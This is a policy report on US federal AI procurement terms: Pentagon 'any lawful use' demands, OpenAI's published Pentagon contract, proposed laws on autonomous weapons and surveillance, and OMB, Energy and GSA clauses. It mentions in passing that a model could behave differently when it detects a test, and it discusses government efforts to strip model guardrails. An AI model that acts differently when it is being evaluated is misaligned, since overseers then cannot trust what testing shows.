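Google and xAI also supply the Pentagon, but the fact that their models run on its networks is weak evidence about the terms they accepted. On December 9, 2025, Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff, which launched with Google's Gemini. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that the department had cleared the platform for sensitive but unclassified information and for tasks such as writing and research. The launch came a month before Hegseth called for "any lawful use", so Google could have joined without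 agreeing to that term.

Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe a plan to put xAI's Grok model on both classified and unclassified networks. Classified work makes the question of permitted uses more pressing, but the plan doesn't show what xAI has signed or which exceptions it has kept.

Two developers can also accept the same phrase on different terms. One might deliver a model that still refuses certain requests, or negotiate a contract that names the laws currently restricting a use. Another might give the Pentagon a version with those refusals removed. NSPM-11 is closer to the second arrangement because it requires AI to be "steerable", which it defines as being able to have its internal behavior shaped to pursue given objectives.

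### Using contracts to remove a developer's restrictions

CSET and the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted agencies to use contracts to make AI suppliers more careful. Hegseth used the same power to remove precautions that developers had adopted on their own. If a developer drops a restriction to keep its federal work, the government's buying power has changed its behavior, but whether the result is safer depends on whether the restriction was a good one.

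The administration would say that many of these restrictions are a private company's political judgments about war and surveillance, not safety measures, and that the company has no mandate to impose them on the armed forces. The administration's own policy, NSPM-11, also contains safeguards. It requires agencies to test AI systems and forbids them to use AI for unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. Rhetoric aside, Horowitz finds more continuity than change in the policy.

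Still, the January strategy shows that the terms the government sets depend heavily on who holds office. A future administration could use the clauses and termination powers that this one is building to demand stricter limits on military AI, or to remove the few that remain. People who support stronger purchasing powers because they expect them to improve safety are assuming that future officials will share that aim.

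### Reliability and the buyer's own tests

A use can be lawful even if the model does it badly. For example, the law may permit an officer to use a model to pick out targets, while the developer knows from its own tests that the model gives wrong answers with high confidence when the images are poor. If the contract allows any lawful use, the developer has no contractual right to withhold the model from that use. This objection applies more to fully autonomous weapons than to mass domestic surveillance, where the greater worry may be that the model works very well.

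The administration replies that the buyer can test the model and decide for itself. The Pentagon knows its missions better than any developer does, and it can test the model against classified data that the developer may never see. Commanders also routinely accept imperfect equipment because the alternative may be worse. NSPM-11 supports this reply with standard testing methods and a planned "test range" for national security uses of AI. Nguyen sees this as bringing testing in-house, after the Biden administration relied on voluntary tests at a civilian agency.

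But the government's own lawyers have cast doubt on its ability to do this. At a July 30 hearing in Anthropic's case, they argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. If they are right, the department has good reason to worry about what a supplier might do to a model, and also to listen when the supplier warns that the model is not ready.

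The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a military AI project. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in the field, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff the department's guidelines for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February (NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, but the findings suggest that the department has limited capacity to check AI systems.

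Hegseth's strategy also creates pressure to cut back whatever testing there is. He lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and he set up a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. A 30-day target for deploying new models leaves little time to find failures that a developer may have spent months studying.

But the objection about reliability does not necessarily justify a veto. A developer could tell the Pentagon everything it knows about a model's weaknesses and leave the decision to commanders, who would be answerable if they ignored the warning. This would keep authority where the administration wants it and give officials the information they need to use that authority well. The public text of NSPM-11 does not require suppliers to disclose known weaknesses.

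## The view that contracts are a poor substitute for law

CSET and Hegseth want different things from AI suppliers, but both would use federal contracts to get them. In March 2026, Tillipman argued that contracts are the wrong place to settle questions about domestic surveillance, lethal targeting and the oversight of intelligence agencies.

Tillipman calls the current arrangement "regulation by contract". Officials and a single company negotiate the terms in private, so the public learns what they agreed only if one side publishes it. The terms bind only the parties that signed, who can rewrite them without a vote or a public hearing. If the government breaks them, the company usually has to seek a remedy afterwards. Congress has to pass a statute in public, and the statute covers the government's conduct whichever company supplied the model. Tillipman thinks the administration's rewrite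 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) makes the problem worse, because without the standard procedures more depends on what each company can negotiate.

Her complaint about secrecy fits individual deals better than standard clauses. GSA published drafts of its AI clause for comment, and four civil-liberties groups objected in April 2026. *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026) describes the comments filed jointly by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Protect Democracy Project and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The draft would have made vendors license their AI to the government for "all lawful purposes". It also said that AI systems "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's own discretionary policies. EFF concluded that a company would have to disable any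 guardrail that got in the way of a government request. That requirement goes further than "any lawful use" alone, which leaves the model's own refusals in place.

EFF accepts that governments can use purchasing to pursue policy and would like them, for example, to favor open-source software. But it objects that a standard clause can also weaken safety practices in every contract that contains it.

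The executive branch can remove its own safeguards just as easily. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security came with a framework that banned certain uses and set minimum risk-management practices. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) notes that NSPM-11 replaced the memorandum without providing a comparable framework.

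### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its deal with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, hours after Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. The two sides had negotiated for only a few days, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that the deal was "rushed". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses that the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. Anthropic had insisted on much the same limits on surveillance and weapons.

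The contract language that OpenAI published is weaker than these red lines. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then refers to existing law and policy. It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so that clause prohibits nothing if none of them does. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analyst who reads this as allowing a person to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

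The original surveillance terms covered "private information". SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that this did not stop the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. On March 2, Altman announced additional terms on X. The first clause bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. The second specifies that this includes deliberate tracking or monitoring, even with commercially acquired data.

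Tillipman attributes the change to public backlash, not to formal legal review. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who conceded that the first version "left legitimate questions unanswered". Brown thought the new language dealt with them, but added that people should not have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies. OpenAI does not appear to have since released the full agreement or announced further amendments.

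### Who decides what the terms mean

The March surveillance clause begins with "Consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman thinks this phrase could either limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal or reinforce the ban. She leans toward the first reading because the rest of the published text defines its limits in terms of laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. Anthropic, by contrast, had reportedly sought explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself.

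OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated January 25, 2023, but only for the requirement to test autonomous systems. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and Trump has since ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Even where the contract fixes the text of a rule, government lawyers can change how they interpret it.

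The word "intentionally" creates another gap. As EFF notes, the government has insisted for years that it collects Americans' communications only incidentally, in programs aimed at people abroad. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of U.S. Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were American, the military would have obtained sensitive data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

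"Surveillance" may also cover less than it seems. According to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that the word means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. The March terms mention the "use" of commercially acquired information, which Laperruque finds encouraging. But the published text does not define "tracking" or "monitoring". A military unit might therefore argue that it could use the model to build profiles of Americans from records the Pentagon had already bought.

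The public cannot easily find out what the Pentagon thinks the law allows. Laperruque reports that the executive branch has never disclosed why it believes these data purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, and no independent court has ruled on them.

OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Laperruque considers this restriction meaningful because those agencies use a lot of purchased data, but asks whether they could get another part of the department to run tasks for them. The two clauses that OpenAI published on March 2 do not contain this exclusion, so it could be a contract term or only an assurance.

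### What OpenAI's technical safeguards add

OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. It runs the models on cloud servers, not on devices in the field, and it controls the "safety stack", the technical protections around the models. These include classifiers, programs that can detect prohibited requests or answers. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the department use the system, and the company says it has not supplied models without safety training.

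Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because it can stop a prohibited use as it happens. The cloud restriction also makes it hard to use the model in a drone that has to work without a connection. OpenAI argues that the agreement rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device.

A model can influence whom a weapon hits without running on the weapon. According to a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief, described in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), xAI's model Grok contributed to work in Palantir's Maven system that helped the military strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war. Even if a person approves every strike, that pace leaves little time to question the model's contribution.

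The published terms also leave a conflict between OpenAI's safety stack and the Pentagon's permission to use the models for all lawful purposes. If a filter blocks a lawful request, the Pentagon could point to the permission and OpenAI to its claim of full discretion over the filters. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's January strategy, which calls for models without such constraints, suggests the Pentagon would insist on the permission. Altman told employees he hoped having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. The safeguards therefore depend partly on OpenAI remaining hard to replace. NSPM-11's rule on material modifications may also make them harder to maintain, because OpenAI could need the Pentagon's approval to tighten its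 classifiers.

### What a supplier can do about a breach

Suppose a military unit uses OpenAI's model to monitor Americans, and OpenAI believes the contract forbids this. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement "as with any contract", but its options depend on which kind of agreement it signed, and it has not disclosed this.

Under a FAR contract, OpenAI would normally have to keep supplying the model while it took a claim to the contracting officer and then appealed to a board or a court. The process can take months or years, and the usual remedy is money. That remedy suits a dispute over unpaid work, but misuse of a model may not have cost OpenAI any money. The Americans the unit monitored would have a much stronger grievance, but they are not parties to the contract.

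Much of the reporting suggests that the Pentagon's AI deals are other transaction agreements, in which case OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI's agreement could let it suspend service during a dispute, or could contain no procedure for resolving disputes. A developer that supplies the military through an integrator may have to rely on its commercial contract with the integrator instead.

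Termination is a blunt remedy even for a developer that has a clear right to it. The developer has to withdraw the model from every use, including those it supports, and by then the government has already done what the developer objected to. Tillipman also doubts that a developer could withdraw a model that the military depends on. She cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied heavily on Claude and that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was available.

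### The case for contracts

Contracts can change much faster than statutes. OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on purchased data within days of announcing their deal, whereas a bill can spend most of a year in Congress. The parties to a contract can also write terms to suit one system, such as keeping a particular model on cloud servers. Basumallik and colleagues, who want Congress to do more, accept that technical standards in a statute can quickly become outdated and be hard to adjust.

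This speed can also undermine safeguards. OpenAI strengthened its terms while many of its users and employees were watching, but it and the government could weaken them just as quickly without telling anyone.

Defenders of contracts can also reply that contracts add to the law without replacing it. As Tillipman acknowledges, the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) limit the government regardless of what it agrees with OpenAI. A contract can also forbid what the law allows. The March terms may do this for purchased data, which the government seems to regard as lawful to buy and use. Even an imperfect limit of this kind is better than none until Congress acts.

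But the existing legal limits have often been loose. Laperruque notes that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under FISA, one of the laws OpenAI's contract cites as protection. The contract also cites Executive Order 12333, which was the basis for programs that gathered data on millions of people. A president can amend that order without Congress. The reply is therefore strongest where a statute clearly forbids something, and weaker for new uses of AI that no court has considered.

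### Proposals in Congress

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for plans and reports on military AI rather than restricting the Pentagon's use of it, usually through the annual defense policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The fiscal year 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 and to explain why. An earlier act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, so the committees should hear about the new version even if the public does not.

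The 2026 act also requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, but the framework isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year. A powerful model that only a small team uses could fall outside the requirement.

Several bills introduced in 2026 would go further. Just Security compared the Senate proposals, and Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) described a House bill.

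| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans AI for nuclear launch, certain domestic surveillance and lethal force without appropriate human judgment; allows waivers for lethal force |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Requires testing and certification of autonomous weapons |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Makes a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements |
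| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Requires audits and records for high-consequence uses |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Requires designs that preserve human judgment, and records of targeting decisions |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs | Requires human oversight of lethal force and, for five years, a non-AI check of AI-generated targets |

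The Senate Armed Services Committee included parts of these proposals in its draft NDAA for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on June 10. The draft would ban AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons and from applying lethal force without appropriate human judgment. It would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Unlike Slotkin's bill, the draft has no waiver for lethal force. These bans would apply to the Pentagon whichever developer it bought from, and no later contract could remove them.

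Much would still depend on how a statute was interpreted. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, which does not clearly define it. The Senate draft adds detail by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system record how it selected targets. But Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, finds the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. The Pentagon and its critics could argue about the meaning of a statute much as they now argue about OpenAI's contract.

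The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update Directive 3000.09 within a year and set up a program for reporting AI incidents. The update would extend the directive to AI used in mission planning and target selection, which an analyst in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change." The updated directive could therefore cover targeting work that OpenAI's cloud restriction does not prevent.

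The House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Senate Democrats blocked the legislation that month over the war with Iran (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). By mid-October only the committee had approved the Senate version, and the act does not appear to have become law by early December. Negotiators from the two chambers still have to agree on a single text, so any of the new limits could be dropped.

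Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress does write detailed rules for autonomous weapons, it could make them expire after one or two years. This would force lawmakers to revisit rules that may no longer fit the technology. It would also mean the limits lapse if Congress fails to renew them in time.

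## What the OMB memoranda and the GSA clause require of developers

Civilian agencies already attach conditions to the language models they buy, although Congress has not settled what the Pentagon may do with AI. These conditions come from a series of OMB memoranda and a contract clause that GSA finished in September 2026. They mostly concern documentation, political neutrality and the handling of government data, and they place little restriction on how developers train models or test them before release. None specifically requires developers to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who obtained the weights could run a copy of the model.

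### The rules before the neutrality memorandum

OMB issued its first memorandum devoted to buying AI, M-24-18, in September 2024, under President Biden. It exempted national security systems, common commercial products with AI built in, and AI that a contractor chose to use incidentally. Its strictest provisions covered systems that could affect people's rights or safety. For those, it called for documentation of how the system performed and where it fell short, and for vendors to report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours. For general-purpose generative models, it also called for information on how the vendor had trained and evaluated them.

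Very few developers can have signed a contract under M-24-18, because it covered only solicitations and contract extensions from March 23, 2025, and the Trump administration replaced it on April 3.

Two memoranda replaced the earlier guidance that day. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 governs how they buy it. Neither has an expiry date or applies to national security systems.

The strictest part of M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, which the Department of Energy summarizes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, safety or access to essential services. An agency has to test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and keep monitoring it. The developer may have to supply information, but the agency has to do the testing, and it tests for its own purpose. A benefits office, for example, would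 check whether a model reads claims accurately, not whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

M-25-22 has applied to new solicitations since about the start of October 2025. It exempts embedded and incidental AI in much the same way as Biden's memorandum. Most of its requirements are ones a careful commercial customer would set. Agencies must keep their rights over government data, make it practical to switch vendors and prefer American AI. They must also stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without permission. This last rule does affect how developers build models, but only by denying them one source of data.

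### What the neutrality memorandum asks for

In his July 2025 order on "woke AI", President Trump criticized how developers build their models, citing an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers. The order's neutrality principle forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. The order also directed OMB to let vendors meet this principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. A developer can therefore, at least in theory, keep a political slant in its model if it discloses that slant.

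OMB's memorandum on the order, M-26-04, accordingly consists mostly of requests for documents. It covers every LLM that an agency buys, however the agency plans to deploy or modify it. It exempts national security systems, contractors' incidental use, and models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source license, though agencies should still check the open-source models before using them. Agencies have to apply its documentation rules to image generators only "where practicable", even though an image generator was Trump's leading example. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless it is extended.

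Vought sets out a minimum that agencies must request in every solicitation for an LLM:

- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer describes appropriate and inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training process, known risks and test scores;
- guides or tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles, for which an ordinary inbox is enough.

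The largest developers already publish usage policies, system cards and user guides for their main models, so meeting the minimum takes them very little extra work. A reseller may find it harder because it has to get the documents from the developer. The memorandum doesn't set a standard for what a card must contain, and a vendor doesn't have to supply all three types of card.

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, such as when the public will talk to the model. These enhanced disclosures can include system prompts, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the results of tests for political bias. Agencies can also ask whether any training took place outside the United States, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. A company that modifies someone else's model may have to disclose what it changed.

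Enhanced disclosure reveals more about how a model was built than the minimum does, but only about bias and accuracy. Vought tells agencies that any extra request should focus on actions "directly relevant" to the two principles. The memorandum therefore gives an agency little basis for asking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it behaved differently when it detected a test. An agency could still ask under some other authority.

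Following an instruction in Trump's order, Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights "where practicable", so they can still demand them when they have no practical alternative. This protects a developer's trade secrets from its customer, but it doesn't require the developer to protect the weights from anyone else.

A footnote allows agencies to use the disclosures to compare bids as well as check compliance, if the solicitation includes suitable evaluation factors. This may turn out to matter more than the minimum list, because an agency could reward a developer for publishing more about its testing. Tillipman expects voluntary practices to become requirements in this way, though the memorandum does not require agencies to reward fuller disclosure.

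### The Energy Department's version

The Department of Energy turned these instructions into a binding contract term in May 2026. Under its clause, the government is obliged to accept and pay for the work only if the contractor complies with both principles and with the clause's transparency duties. A contractor could therefore lose payment over missing documents as well as over a biased model, if the department discovers the failure.

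The Department of Energy also changed the test of neutrality. OMB's wording concerns what developers intentionally put into a model, while the Energy clause requires that a system's default behavior not consistently lean for or against any party or point of view. The Energy clause therefore also covers any political lean that a model picks up from its training data without anyone intending it.

If the department finds material, systematic bias, the contractor has to fix it at no extra cost. The possible remedies include adjusting the model and, for repeated inaccuracy, additional training, so the clause can indirectly affect how models are trained. But the contractor may change the system's configuration instead, and most contractors would presumably try rewriting the system prompt first because that is far cheaper than retraining a frontier model.

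Parts of the clause go well beyond political bias. The contractor must document the system's known failure modes and give advance written notice of material changes to safety policies that are likely to affect the system's outputs. On request, the contractor must also describe the red-teaming it did before deployment, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OMB's memorandum mentions red-teaming only as a check on bias, but the Energy clause requires a description of whatever red-teaming took place, though it doesn't set a minimum amount.

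The letter that accompanies the clause also requires contractors to keep audit logs, protect systems against adversarial manipulation and secure data pipelines. It calls for testing for security vulnerabilities before a system goes into operation. These duties are the closest the civilian terms come to requiring security for model weights, but they apply to the system that the department uses, so they would not cover a copy of the same model in the developer's own research cluster.

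The duty to pass the clause down to subcontractors "at all tiers" appears in the instructions to contracting officers but not in the clause. A contractor that had signed only the clause could argue that it never agreed to pass anything on. Contracting officers could easily fix this drafting problem by adding a sentence to each contract.

### GSA drops the lawful-purpose license

GSA's clause applies to contracts that GSA administers, including those that other agencies use to make purchases. GSA published a first draft on March 6, 2026, a second on June 17 and a final version at the end of September. The clause's scope and its requirements for developers changed a lot across the three versions.

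GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, contained the lawful-purpose license and the ban on refusals that EFF and others criticized in April. But the ban did not require a vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights. A developer would have had to remove filters and instructions that blocked lawful requests, but apparently could have kept the refusals it had trained into the model.

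The license would have been awkward for companies that resell AI. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to guarantee that its AI supplier complied with every provision, even though it had bought access to the model under a standard online agreement it could not negotiate.

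In June GSA replaced the March license and removed the March ban on refusals. The new license covered only the purposes in the contract or order and the features that the vendor sold commercially, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). If a commercial product comes with safety filters, this wording gives an agency no obvious right to a version without them. Will's October description of the final clause does not mention the March provisions returning. Civilian buyers thus appear to have given up a demand that the Pentagon still makes in its contracts.

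The final clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to Wiley. A developer's usage policy still applies where it doesn't conflict with the clause, and there should be fewer conflicts without the broad license.

### Three versions of neutrality

On political neutrality, GSA's second draft was stricter than its first. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system was truthful and free of ideological dogma, and it named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such dogma. In June GSA removed both the example and the words "commercial efforts", so contractors had to "ensure" compliance. Pullin and colleagues point out that the June draft also listed ways ideology might enter a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

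A company that resells a model controls very few of these. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, told GSA that its members generally could not guarantee a model's neutrality (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything another company's model does.

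GSA mostly gave way in the final clause, which requires "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model so that it answers factual questions, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and admits uncertainty. Tillipman's reaction was "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026). She thought the changes showed how unworkable the neutrality requirement was, both technically and as a contract term, though GSA could not abandon it entirely while Trump's order stood.

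This requirement refers to training more plainly than any other civilian term, and it is one of the easiest to satisfy. Developers already want their models to be accurate and to admit uncertainty, if only because customers complain when models make things up. The clause doesn't set a minimum score, so a developer could probably show reasonable efforts by describing its existing work.

The final clause keeps some of the earlier drafts' political content. Contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles", though the clause no longer lists those principles. The government also keeps its right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports tests for bias but told Will that she didn't know what this phrase meant. She worried that officials could label content they disliked as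 ideological and refuse to work with its maker. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also saw some room for officials to pressure a vendor, but less than in the earlier drafts.

### Government data

GSA's rules on data are much more specific and probably require more work. Under the March draft, the government owned everything its staff put into a system and everything the system produced for them. It also owned "custom developments", such as a version of a model that the contractor had fine-tuned for an agency. The contractor could not use government data to train models for other customers or to guide its marketing. It had to keep the data separate from other customers' data, restrict and log human access, and delete everything when the contract ended. Pullin and colleagues found these core duties largely unchanged in June.

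A developer therefore cannot use an agency's prompts and answers to train its next commercial model, though it can still collect feedback. A company that already keeps its business customers' data separate will find it easier to comply than one that routinely trains its models on conversations.

Industry objected to the breadth of the definitions more than to the principle. Alston & Bird, another law firm, lists requests to exclude system logs from the government's data and to let contractors keep what they had developed independently. GSA largely granted both requests in the final version. Wiley reports that the agency excluded technical information that systems generate and widened the protection for "background data", meaning material that existed before the contract or that the company developed separately.

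GSA's final clause also protects records that exist because the government used the model under the contract, if they reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Records can meet this test together even if none would alone. For example, a series of queries might show which country's ports an agency was studying, even if no single query did. Tillipman had proposed a very similar test at a GSA listening session in July.

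### Model changes and suspension

The March draft required contractors to make a reasonable effort to offer agencies access to both an old model and its replacement for at least 30 days before withdrawing the old one, or 15 days for a minor version, so that agencies could compare them. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, says the final clause includes a similar right to try successor models and recommends that private buyers copy it. This advice suggests how federal terms might spread, but it isn't evidence that any private contract has changed.

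The final clause also requires contractors to report changes that make a model worse. According to Will, they have seven days to report material increases in bias, weaker safety guardrails and less truthful outputs. This is one of the few GSA terms directly about safety. A developer that loosened a filter would have to tell the agency, but it would not need permission and could give notice after the change.

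The final text gives the government more power to suspend use of a system than either draft did. Both drafts allowed suspension until the contractor had fixed the system's performance problems. The final text allows it "at any time" and does not mention performance. An agency could therefore stop using a model because of a problem it only suspected, or because of a political disagreement. If the developer charges by usage, suspension immediately cuts off its income from that agency.

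### Suppliers and open models

In March GSA made the main contractor responsible for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system, whether or not that company was a subcontractor. The June draft divided suppliers into four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider) and gave each its own flowdown clause. It still did not resolve the case of a developer that publishes a model for free and does not know that a federal contractor is using it. Nvidia argued that the rule would shut such developers' models out of federal contracts because the developers could not meet the flowdown duties.

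Nvidia wanted obligations to "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely takes that approach. It defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data in connection with the contract. A developer that receives an agency's prompts on its own servers would have to accept the clause. If an integrator runs the model on separate computers and the developer never sees the prompts, the clause appears not to cover the developer.

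In that second arrangement, the duty to train a model for accuracy may not fall on anyone who can carry it out, because the developer has signed nothing and the integrator did not train the model. According to Wiley, the integrator must still use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors and must report material violations within 72 hours. But the vetting duty does not cover a developer that is not a subcontractor. The integrator can test and configure the finished model, or choose a different one.

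The rules on foreign AI also softened. The March draft banned every component that a non-U.S. entity had made or controlled, which would have covered much open-source software. By June, contractors only had to "maximize" their use of models under American jurisdiction and control. The final version does not require contractors to pass the rules on foreign control down to makers of "fully open" models, whose code, training data and weights are all public, or to suppliers of other open-source components. This exception does not cover models for which only the weights are public, so many of the best-known open models remain subject to the rules.

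### What the comments changed

The timing strongly suggests that industry pressure caused many of these changes. GSA had told companies it would consider comments on the March draft but ruled out a formal response (GSA, 2026), so there is no official explanation of each decision. The June draft drew more than 75 comments. The final neutrality wording, the narrower flowdown and the test for usage records all match objections or proposals made in those comments or at the listening session.

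Companies had also won several concessions in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists protection for trade secrets, a cap on the cost of decommissioning a model, and written notice with a chance to fix a violation before termination for cause. Civil-liberties groups opposed some of the same provisions as industry, particularly the ban on refusals and the neutrality rule. It is hard to say whose objections counted for more on those provisions.

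Palantir's main request was that GSA withdraw the rule. It argued that the agency had no independent authority to issue one for the whole government. GSA went ahead with the rule and also extended the clause to word processors and similar tools, which the June draft had excluded as common commercial products.

The comments made the clause more workable but did little to extend it to how developers manage dangerous capabilities. The main disputes were over data, liability and control of the product, the usual concerns of companies negotiating a sale.

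### Whether the clause has reached the schedule

The clause has been mandatory for new GSA contracts within its scope since October 19, 2026, under a memorandum called RGO-2026-01.

The AI clause's addition to the Multiple Award Schedule, through which many agencies buy AI, is less certain. GSA first planned to add the clause in a schedule update, Refresh 31, then moved it to Refresh 32 after the March comments. GSA's *Attachment for SF30* (2026), the notice for Refresh 32, lists a new term on diversity programs among the added clauses, but no AI clause. GSA then planned to include it in Refresh 34 on November 6. By early December there was no clear public confirmation that it had done so.

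Even if the update had come on time, it would not have bound every company on the schedule that day, because GSA changes existing schedule contracts through a mass modification that each contractor has to accept. A developer whose model reaches agencies through an older schedule contract may still be selling under the previous terms.

### The terms in force

The current terms could outlast the memoranda behind them. The Energy Department's letter has no end date, and GSA's clause stays in effect until the agency rescinds or replaces it. If OMB let M-26-04 lapse in December 2027, a clause in a signed contract would remain until the parties changed it or the contract ended.

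The table separates duties to act from duties to disclose, because a developer can describe its training in full without changing any of it.

| Term | Training | Pre-release testing | Security of model weights | Deployment | Government data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | No | No; agencies test high-impact systems before use | No | Yes, through agencies' duties for high-impact AI | Only through agencies' own duties |
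| M-25-22 | Only a limit on training with agency data | No | No | Yes: monitoring and ease of switching vendors | Yes |
| M-26-04, minimum | Disclosure, usually a summary in a model card | Disclosure, usually test scores | No | Disclosure: use policy and user guides | No |
| M-26-04, enhanced | Disclosure on request | Disclosure of tests for bias and accuracy | No | Disclosure of system prompts and filters | No |
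| Energy Department clause | Possible as a remedy for bias or inaccuracy | Disclosure of red-teaming on request | No | Yes: neutral defaults, notice of changes, annual checks | Disclosure of handling practices |
| GSA clause, final version | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity | Disclosure of testing methods on request | No | Yes: notice of changes, government tests, suspension | Yes, in detail |

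## Whether agencies can check and enforce the terms

Most of the civilian terms require a developer to disclose something, so they work only if the developer makes the disclosure and someone at the agency can judge it. For example, GSA's rule on model changes gives a developer seven days to report a material change that weakens its safeguards. This could include an update that makes a model the agency already has access to much more willing to help write malicious code.

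A developer can report a problem only if it knows about it. A developer knows when it deliberately loosens a filter, but retraining a model to be more helpful can accidentally weaken its refusals, and the developer would discover this only by rerunning its safety tests on the new version. GSA's clause does not appear to set a minimum amount of testing, so a developer that tests less may also have less to report. The developer also makes the first judgment about whether a change is material, and it does not notify the agency if it decides the change was minor.

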